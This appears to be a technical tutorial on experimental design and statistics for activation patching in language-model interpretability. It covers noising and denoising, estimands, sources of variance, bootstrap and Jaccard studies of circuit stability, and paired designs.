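# Experimental design and statistics for reliable activation patching

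## What activation patching measures and why its results vary

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one prompt, replaces a chosen internal value (an activation) with the value it took during another run, and measures how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, use it mostly on language models. The change in output varies with the prompt and the replacement value, so published results are usually averages over many runs. To interpret such an average, a reader has to know what was averaged and how much the result might change if someone else repeated the work.

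A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. A component is whichever part of the model the researcher intervenes on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a connection between two of them, or a smaller part.

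### Three runs on one pair of prompts

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the person who receives the drink, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Patching requires a second prompt that differs in the detail of interest. Here, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer. The original is the clean prompt and the altered version is the corrupted prompt.

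The researcher runs the model once on each of the two prompts and stores the activations. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on one of the prompts again but replaces the chosen component's output with the value stored from the other prompt. All later layers then compute with the substituted value. The run that supplied the value is called the donor. The chosen component might be head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to copy the right name to the output.

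Most IOI studies summarise the result as the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 IOI sentences. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 on a single sentence means the model makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the subtraction also cancels the effect of any part of the model that raises both logits equally, such as a mechanism that detects that a name should come next.

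A patch can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. Noising one attention head lowers the clean run's logit difference to +2.4, an effect of −1.2. Denoising the same head raises the corrupted run's to −2.3, an effect of +0.7. Opposite signs are expected, because noising does damage and denoising repairs it. The sizes also differ, which need not be a measurement error. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two directions estimate different quantities, and that the gap between them is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

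Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with two toy circuits. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone doesn't break it because B still produces it. A component can therefore look irrelevant under one method and decisive under the other.

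Ablation, a related method, replaces an activation with zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated prompt to remove the information it carries. The rule that generates the replacements is called the baseline distribution. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model uses.

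Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as the aspirin patients take for a headache the treatment caused. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then used the same approach to find where a larger GPT-2 model recalls facts, by adding random noise to the subject of a sentence and restoring one clean activation at a time.

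### From one effect to an average

For one prompt x and one donor d, write Y(x) for the output metric in the unpatched run and Y(x, d) for the same metric in the patched run. The patching effect is

τ(x, d) = Y(x, d) − Y(x).

There is nothing to estimate here. As Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note, anyone with access to the model can compute the effect for a fixed prompt and a fixed corruption exactly. Few people care about one sentence, though. The usual claim is about a component's role in a task, and that claim concerns the average effect over all the prompts and donors the researcher has in mind:

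μ = E[τ(X, D)],

where X and D are a prompt and a donor drawn at random from stated distributions. This population mean is an estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. The word has an official meaning in medicine. The International Council for Harmonisation, ICH, which issues guidelines for drug trials, defines an estimand as a precise description of a treatment effect, one that compares outcomes "in the same patients under different treatment conditions". The systematic review *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* keeps it apart from the estimator, which is the statistical method, and the estimate, which is the number that comes out. For patching, the estimand includes the population of prompts, the component, the direction of the patch, the baseline distribution, the metric and the summary (mean, median or something else). It also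 takes the rest of the model as it stands: Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, warn that single patches generally cannot show whether a head would have the same effect once an earlier head has changed.

A study includes only a sample of prompts. The following invented results come from noising one head on five IOI prompts, each with its own donor.

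| Prompt | Logit difference, unpatched | Logit difference, patched | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.7 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

The estimated mean effect is −1.0, but the individual effects range from −0.2 to −1.9, and five other prompts would have given a somewhat different mean. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the individual effects, is 0.70. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary from one sample of five prompts to the next. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, here 0.70/√5, or 0.31. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that includes the true population mean in 95% of repeated studies. With five prompts, and assuming the effects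 roughly follow a bell curve, it extends 2.78 standard errors to either side, from −1.87 to −0.13. The head probably matters on average, but the data are compatible with anything from a trivial average effect to a large one. With 500 prompts and the same mean and spread, the interval would be about −1.06 to −0.94.

A component's mean effect can have a narrow confidence interval even when its effect varies widely between prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once on 1000 pairs of IOI prompts and found that the logit difference fell by 3.68 ± 0.15 (95% interval). That interval implies a standard error of about 0.077 and a standard deviation between pairs of about 2.4 logits.

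The standard error measures variance, the scatter of estimates from one sample to the next, but not bias, a systematic gap between a procedure's average result and the quantity of interest. Nanda gives an example from GPT-2 small, where "John" is a more common token than "Mary" and a fixed term near the end of the network raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the typical logit difference. If every test sentence has "Mary" as the right name, the measured preference for the right name will be about one logit too low, and adding more such sentences will shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. Adding the mirror-image sentences, where "John" is right, cancels the term. Subtracting the unpatched run's score from the patched run's also cancels it, which is a good reason to report patching effects rather than raw patched scores.

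### Why a deterministic network gives noisy results

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that the result for a given input and intervention is therefore also fixed, and becomes random only when the researcher draws the input and the intervention from larger sets. In the table, rerunning prompt 4 would return −0.2 every time, so the sampling error comes from which prompts end up in the sample.

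In a clinical trial, a patient receives either the drug or the placebo, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person at the same time under the other treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues pointed out that it does not arise for a neural network, because the researcher can run the same prompt under any intervention. If the five prompts had been patients, every row would have a gap in one of the two middle columns. Suppose only prompts 2 and 4 had received the patch. The patched group would average 3.75 and the unpatched group 2.97, so the patch would appear to raise the score by 0.78, even though it lowered the score on every prompt. Random assignment gives the right answer on average over many such trials, but any one small trial can be far off, because differences between patients get mixed up with the effect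 of the treatment.

Patching measures the effect on each sampled prompt directly, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about other prompts and other donors. If the population were small enough to run in full (every sentence that a fixed set of sentence frames and names can produce, with every permitted donor), there would be no sampling error and no need for a confidence interval. A clinical trial would still need one even if it enrolled every patient in the world, because it can't directly observe the treatment's effect on each patient.

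### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is the sample of prompts. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, sentence frames whose slots take random names, places and objects, and a head's effect can depend on any of these. The resulting error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. This assumes that each prompt is drawn independently from the population. A thousand sentences from one template, with only the names changed, reveal little about the other 14. No number of IOI sentences supports a claim about a different kind of text, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompts used to obtain them.

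Donors and noise draws add variation even when the prompt stays the same. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from a sentence with three random names, and other names would have given a different value. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise three times as large as the usual spread of the model's input vectors, so each draw damages the prompt a little differently. This variation averages out too, if the study keeps drawing new donors or noise. If it reuses a single donor for all prompts, that donor's peculiarities influence every effect in the same way, and adding prompts doesn't remove them.

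Random sampling adds noise when a study scores the model's generated text instead of its logits. The model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so two patched runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. Scoring repeated generations reduces this noise, and scoring the logits avoids it.

Floating-point error is the one exception to the calculator comparison. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the sum. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He showed that a language model's forward pass repeats exactly on identical input, but that the order of additions depends on the batch size, the number of prompts processed together. He's test requested 1000 completions of one prompt from a server, with the model always choosing the most probable token.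 The server returned 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. For a single next token, the change is usually tiny. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran the same questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen others. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%, mainly where several tokens were almost equally probable.

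Higher numerical precision is a better remedy for rounding fluctuations than more prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found fluctuations roughly five to eleven times smaller in the number format FP16 than in BF16, which keeps fewer digits. Running the patched and unpatched versions at the same batch size also helps, since otherwise a small rounding difference enters the patching effect. This matters little for a head that moves the logit difference by 1, but more in a search through thousands of components with effects near zero.

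Much of the error in gradient approximation is bias, which averaging over more prompts does not remove. Exact patching needs one forward pass for each component and prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, treats the model as locally linear and multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation. This gives approximate effects for all components at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that it is 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head and position in the largest GPT-2 model on a 100-token prompt. The approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. It is off where the model is nonlinear between the two activation values. Méloux and colleagues found that approximate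 scores also vary more from prompt to prompt, relative to their mean, than exact ones.

More data does not reduce the variation that comes from the analyst's choices, which include the direction of the patch, the baseline distribution, the metric and the way of summarising effects across prompts. The metric alone can change the order of the results. In a model that chooses between two tokens, a patch that lowers the logit difference from 5 to 4 lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.3% to 98.2%, while one that lowers the difference from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability from 62% to 38%. The two effects are the same size in logits, but the second is more than twenty times as large in probability. Neither result is an error, because the metrics measure different things. The same is true of zero and mean ablation, and of noising and denoising. Méloux and colleagues therefore measure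 sensitivity to such choices separately from sampling variance. A confidence interval covers only sampling variance, so two laboratories that make different choices can report narrow intervals around different numbers and both be right about their own estimand.

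## Resampling studies: how much effects and circuits change

A confidence interval shows how much one component's average effect might change with a new sample of prompts. Many patching studies use these averages to select a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. Several groups have tested how stable circuits are by repeating the whole analysis on resampled, new or reworded prompts. A few hundred prompts can be enough to estimate a single average effect fairly precisely, but the circuit often changes from one sample to the next.

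### The bootstrap and the Jaccard index

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples when the researcher has only one sample. The researcher treats that sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new datasets of the same size from it, putting each item back before drawing the next. Take the five patching effects in the earlier table. One resample might contain −1.9 twice, −0.2, −1.4 and −0.4, with a mean of −1.16. Over many resamples, the standard deviation of these means is about 0.28, close to the standard error of 0.31 from the usual formula. (The bootstrap runs about 10% low with five prompts, and the gap disappears in larger samples.)

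The bootstrap is more useful for circuits than for means, because there is a simple formula for the uncertainty of a mean but not for that of a circuit. Most automated methods for finding circuits score every edge (a connection that carries one component's output to another component's input) on every prompt, average each edge's scores over prompts, and keep the edges with the largest averages. To bootstrap a circuit, the researcher repeats these steps on each resample and compares the resulting circuits.

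The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have 120 distinct edges between them, so their index is 80/120, or 0.67, which is lower than the 80% of edges that each shares with the other.

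A Jaccard index means little without a baseline. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and two random sets of 200 would have an index of about 0.003, so almost any overlap between edge circuits is above chance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from whole components for different tasks in Gemma-2 models had indices of 0.62 to 1.00 under one scoring method, while circuits built from single neurons never exceeded 0.12 in any model. An index of 0.7 would therefore be unremarkable for component circuits but very high for neuron circuits.

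### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues ran the most systematic resampling study so far. They used three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun) and greater-than (completing a year so that it is later than the year in the prompt). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

They first computed the exact patching effect of every edge on every prompt, for GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, which is a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) of about 0.5. For estimates from attribution patching, the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

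A coefficient of 0.5 is not especially large. It was 0.7 in the five-prompt example and about 0.65 for the ablation of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. If the effects are normally distributed, an edge with a coefficient of 0.5 has the same sign on about 98% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues call a component's causal effect volatile, which is a fair word for attribution scores but a strong one for the exact effects.

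To find circuits, they used EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching for edges that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They varied the data in three ways: 100 bootstrap resamples of the original dataset, new datasets for the same task, and paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. They concluded that circuits are sensitive to the exact composition of the dataset, while the general mechanism is more stable when the wording or source of the prompts changes.

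The three averages do not cover the same experiments. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which they considered too simple to paraphrase, and their detailed results include no figures for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. The last column gives the number of edges that EAP-IG selected on the original prompts.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Edges |
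|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 16 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 7 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 7 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 20 |
| Subject-verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 26 |
| Subject-verb, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 25 |
| Subject-verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1 |
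| Mean of all available rows | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| Mean of the five shared rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 | |

On the five combinations that all three methods cover, the bootstrap average drops to 0.43 and the new-dataset average to 0.75. The published averages therefore overstate how stable the bootstrap circuits were on IOI and greater-than. One of the excluded rows has a perfect score, but its circuit has a single edge, so the index can only be 0 or 1.

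Matching the rows widens the gap between the bootstrap and the other two methods. The gap is odd because a bootstrap resample imitates a new sample of the same size from the same source, so the first two columns should be similar. The error rates suggest an explanation. Méloux and colleagues measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the answers differed on 66% of prompts with the bootstrap and on 15% with new datasets, but the circuit from the original data, without resampling, had an error of 65%. In the instruction-tuned model, the corresponding figures were 69%, 22% and 69%.

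Resampling therefore did not make these circuits unfaithful, although Méloux and colleagues interpret the high bootstrap error as showing that it did. The new and paraphrased datasets most likely differed from the original in the number or kind of prompts. If they were larger, their circuits would have been more stable for that reason alone. The bootstrap column is good evidence that circuits from the original datasets were unstable, but the comparison between columns only weakly supports the claim that paraphrasing disturbs a circuit less than resampling does.

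Circuit size also complicates comparisons between models, because replacing one edge lowers the Jaccard index more in a smaller circuit. Méloux and colleagues found the Llama circuits less stable than those of GPT-2 small and suggested that circuits are harder to identify in more capable models. On IOI, however, the Llama circuits had 7 edges and the GPT-2 circuit had 20, so replacing one edge gives an index of 0.75 (6/8) for Llama and 0.90 (19/21) for GPT-2.

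They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges. Two 1000-edge circuits can therefore differ by 111 edges each and still exceed the threshold, but two seven-edge circuits that differ by one edge each fall below it. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one-edge circuit meets the standard. A size-matched baseline would be fairer than a fixed threshold.

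Some circuits do reach such values. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched three times for the circuit that represents whether something is alive, using a different random seed and subset of prompts each time. The indices were between 0.8 and 1.0.

### Why precise effects can give an unstable circuit

Averaging over prompts quickly reduces the noise from variation between them. If an edge's effect has a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the standard error of its mean over n prompts is 0.5/√n of that mean, or 5% at 100 prompts and 1.6% at 1000. Even an attribution score with a coefficient of 1.5 has a relative standard error of only 15% at 100 prompts. The signal-to-noise ratio below 1 that Méloux and colleagues describe is for a single prompt.

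Small errors in the average effects can change which edges a researcher includes in a circuit. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place, with true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.97, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.07, more than twice the true difference of 0.03, so the researcher would choose the weaker edge in about a third of samples. An edge with a true mean of 2.00 would practically never drop out.

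How much the whole circuit changes depends on how many edges crowd around the cutoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a circuit keeps 200 edges and that 40 edges have true scores within 5% of the cutoff, half of them above it and half below, with similar crowding further out. That is a density λ of 400 edges per unit of relative score (40 divided by 0.10). If the errors are independent and roughly normal with relative standard error σ, each of two circuits from separate samples will contain on average

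λσ/√π

edges that the other lacks. With σ at 5%, this is about 11 edges, for a Jaccard index of 189/211, or 0.90. With σ at 15%, it is about 34 edges and the index falls to 0.71. All the individual scores are still quite precise. The edges that come and go are the ones with almost the same score as their replacements.

Using four times as many prompts halves σ and, by this formula, the number of mismatched edges. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rose steadily with the number of images, which matches the formula at least in direction. Real circuits can change more than the formula suggests because many procedures delete edges that no longer connect to anything, so losing one edge can remove others.

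A better edge score can also make circuits more consistent across prompt samples. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that EAP-IG should not give equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs, because an edge's activation may change mostly within a few steps. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in activation over that step. For each task, they drew four samples of 1000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They searched for circuits within one template at a time, because different templates activated different circuits in the same model.

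### Filtering out edges with an uncertain sign

An edge's score is positive if the edge supports the correct answer and negative if it works against it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, applied EAP-IG to 10 samples of the same data. Leaving out edges with a mean score of practically zero, they found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.

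They then used the bootstrap to filter edges. For each edge, they computed the average score in each of 10 resamples, took the mean and standard deviation of these 10 averages, and formed the interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation)/√10.

An edge stayed in the running if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side.

The filter had mixed results on two metrics from MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. Both metrics are based on a curve of faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit reproduces, across a range of circuit sizes. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the full model's behaviour. On the validation data, the filter alone improved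 the first metric in all six combinations of model and task, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 small on IOI. It worsened the second in four of the six, including Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where the area rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues also combined the filter with a different way of assembling the circuit. On the separate test data, this combination beat the standard method on the first metric in four of six cases.

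Dividing the standard deviation of the bootstrap averages by √10 makes the interval about three times narrower than a 95% interval should be. That standard deviation already estimates the standard error of the edge's mean score, because each average comes from a full-sized resample. The resulting interval extends only 1.96/√10, or 0.62, standard errors to either side. Under a normal approximation, and allowing for the extra noise from using only 10 resamples, such an interval contains the true mean about 45% of the time.

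Suppose an edge has a mean score of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.008. The correct 95% interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.026, so the sign is uncertain. The mistaken formula with √10 gives 0.005 to 0.015, which makes the edge look reliably positive. With that formula and a threshold of zero, more than half of the edges with no average effect would pass.

The narrow interval measures how precisely 10 resamples estimate the average over infinitely many resamples. That average is essentially the mean of the original dataset, which the researcher can compute directly. Drawing more resamples would shrink the interval's width towards zero without adding any prompts, and every edge whose mean lies beyond the threshold would eventually pass. The number of resamples therefore changes how strict the filter is. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the first benchmark metric fell from 1.39 with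 5 resamples to 1.25 with 10 and 1.08 with 15. It also fell steadily for Gemma-2 on IOI, but not in the other four model-task combinations.

The filter is still useful. With a threshold of zero, it keeps edges whose mean is more than 0.62 standard errors from zero and discards the least consistent ones, which is a sensible rule of thumb. The evidence for it is the benchmark scores, which do not depend on the interval having the right coverage. But the surviving edges are not necessarily significant at the 5% level. Testing for that would require an interval of the mean ± 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations, with many more than 10 resamples.

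### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

If two samples give circuits with different edges, the model might be using different mechanisms on them, or it might have several interchangeable routes to the same answer and the search happens to keep one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two explanations.

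Their main task was copying. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. The five conditions used different words but the same rule for solving the task. For each condition and each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew new words and prompts three times and used ACDC to extract a circuit from each draw, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC removes an edge if replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

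Repeated draws from the same band provide a baseline for comparing circuits between bands. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from separate draws within one band. Without the second figure, the first might suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so word frequency did influence which edges ACDC kept, but most of the difference between bands also appeared between repeated draws of the same band.

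Circuits from repeated draws worked about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three draws for a band. Yet across the models, a circuit's accuracy on another draw's test prompts was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then grouped the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. The edges common to all five kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This shared core is more stable than any single circuit, but finding it requires extracting several circuits.

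Edges found in just one band were mostly artifacts of the search. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three draws. When ranked by EAP-IG score, a separate measure of importance, most of them fell beyond the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well inside it. This crowding among lower-ranked edges makes circuits change between samples.

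The single-band edges improved accuracy almost as much on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, adding a band's own edges to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Edges for a mechanism specific to one band should have helped the other bands much less.

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a given size. The researchers calculated that three draws per band gave a power of at least 0.89 to detect the observed gaps in edge overlap in four of the five models. They recommend at least five draws for models with a billion parameters or more. Their test of whether edges help their own band more than others had 80% power to detect advantages of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending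 on the model. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to solve a task by one of two rules, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated draws of one rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

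A band's own edges had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the type of ablation, because it shrank to 1.2 points or less when they replaced activations with zero. That argument is not very strong, since zero ablation pushed the three largest models close to chance and left little room for any advantage. With mean ablation the advantage was not significant, but the estimates in those three models were larger, at roughly 5 to 7 points. The experiment makes a separate mechanism for each band unlikely, but it does not exclude a modest preference in each band for its own edges.

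Circuits with a low Jaccard index can also differ in mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a case from entity binding, the task of keeping track of which property belongs to which entity. The circuit from one version of the prompts reproduced 39% of the model's behaviour on another version, whose own circuit reproduced 93%, a gap far larger than the bootstrap noise. Yet these two circuits had an index of 0.46, higher than the 0.385 between the interchangeable draws in Pythia-1.4B. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts separated the two cases, which the index alone could not have done.

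Results that combine many edges can also be more stable than the edges themselves. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two resampled datasets in Gemma-2-2B had indices of 0.58 to 0.77. The steering vectors computed from these circuits (directions added to activations to change the model's behaviour) had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

High accuracy inflates the rate at which two circuits agree on individual prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and two circuits with those accuracies would agree on 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were independent. These agreement rates therefore add little to the transfer results.

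Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared thousands of IOI circuits from GPT-2 small and found 60% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.015. The circuits succeeded at similar rates but on largely unrelated sets of prompts, which is evidence against their being interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, changed the prompts and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mainly changed the method, including the type of ablation, the metric and the size of the circuit.

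### Stability across pruning settings

In Mahale's study, the choice of prompts hardly mattered compared with the choice of method. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short standard statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. They differed in 73.1% of pairs with the same random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, and in 59.4% of pairs with the same metric. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed. Méloux and colleagues likewise found large changes when they altered the analysis settings or the strength of the noise used to corrupt the prompts.

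One response is to vary the settings deliberately and keep the results that don't change. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for the pruning thresholds that reduce a large graph of scored edges to a circuit. The method builds one graph for a prompt, prunes it under B different settings, and gives each edge a stability score equal to the fraction of the B circuits that contain it. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit.

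If the pruning settings simply run from lenient to strict, each circuit contains the next stricter one, and the consensus is just the strictest circuit. Parekh avoided this by combining strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds and the reverse. Across nine such settings, the mean Jaccard index between circuits for the same prompt was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The data and scores were identical throughout, so the pruning thresholds caused all of this disagreement. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that appeared under any setting.

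Parekh tested the consensus nodes by patching their activations from one prompt into another and measuring how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence scores. The consensus nodes clearly matter, but they produced a little over half of the 34.2 shift from patching every node that appeared under any setting.

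The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that repeats a selection on random subsamples of the data and can, under certain assumptions, limit the number of false selections. Parekh notes that this guarantee does not carry over, because the analyst chose a fixed list of settings rather than a random sample. A score of 1 means that an edge survived all nine settings. The score also partly reflects how much influence an edge has. In a larger grid of 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one.

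Each graph describes a single prompt, so the score does not indicate whether the edge would appear for another prompt. Even an edge that passes every threshold on one prompt can be absent on the next. An edge that recurs across bootstrap samples can also disappear under a slightly stricter threshold. Before calling an edge part of a task's circuit, researchers need to vary both the prompts and the settings, and report separately how often the edge appears across each.

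## Statistical theory: pairing, blocking and covariate adjustment

Using more prompts makes an average effect more precise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Pairing, blocking and covariate adjustment can give the same precision with fewer prompts. Pairing compares conditions on the same prompts, blocking balances the mix of prompts in the sample, and covariate adjustment corrects for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance, using a measurement that takes little compute. The theory is old and well understood, but how much it helps in patching depends on correlations that vary across components and tasks.

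### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two attention heads, A or B, has the larger effect. Let a and b be their patching effects on a randomly drawn prompt. The deviation of a − b from its mean is A's deviation minus B's deviation. Squaring this gives the two squared deviations minus twice their product, and averaging over prompts gives

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

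The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. It is positive when the prompts on which A has an unusually large effect tend to be those on which B does too. If the researcher measures A on one random set of prompts and B on another, the covariance is zero. With the same standard deviation σ for both heads and n prompts per head, the standard error of the difference between the means is

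- σ√(2/n) on separate prompts
- σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n) on the same prompts.

With σ = 2, ρ = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is √(8/100), or 0.283, on separate prompts and √(0.8/100), or 0.089, on the same prompts. Both designs take 200 patched runs, but the unpaired one would need 1000 prompts per head to reach the same standard error as the paired one.

Pairing gives a larger standard error than separate prompts when ρ is negative. If ρ were −0.5, the paired standard error would be 0.346. This could happen when one head supports the right answer and another works against it, because their effects have opposite signs and may grow in magnitude together on the same prompts. If the question is which head matters more, flipping the sign of one effect makes the correlation positive.

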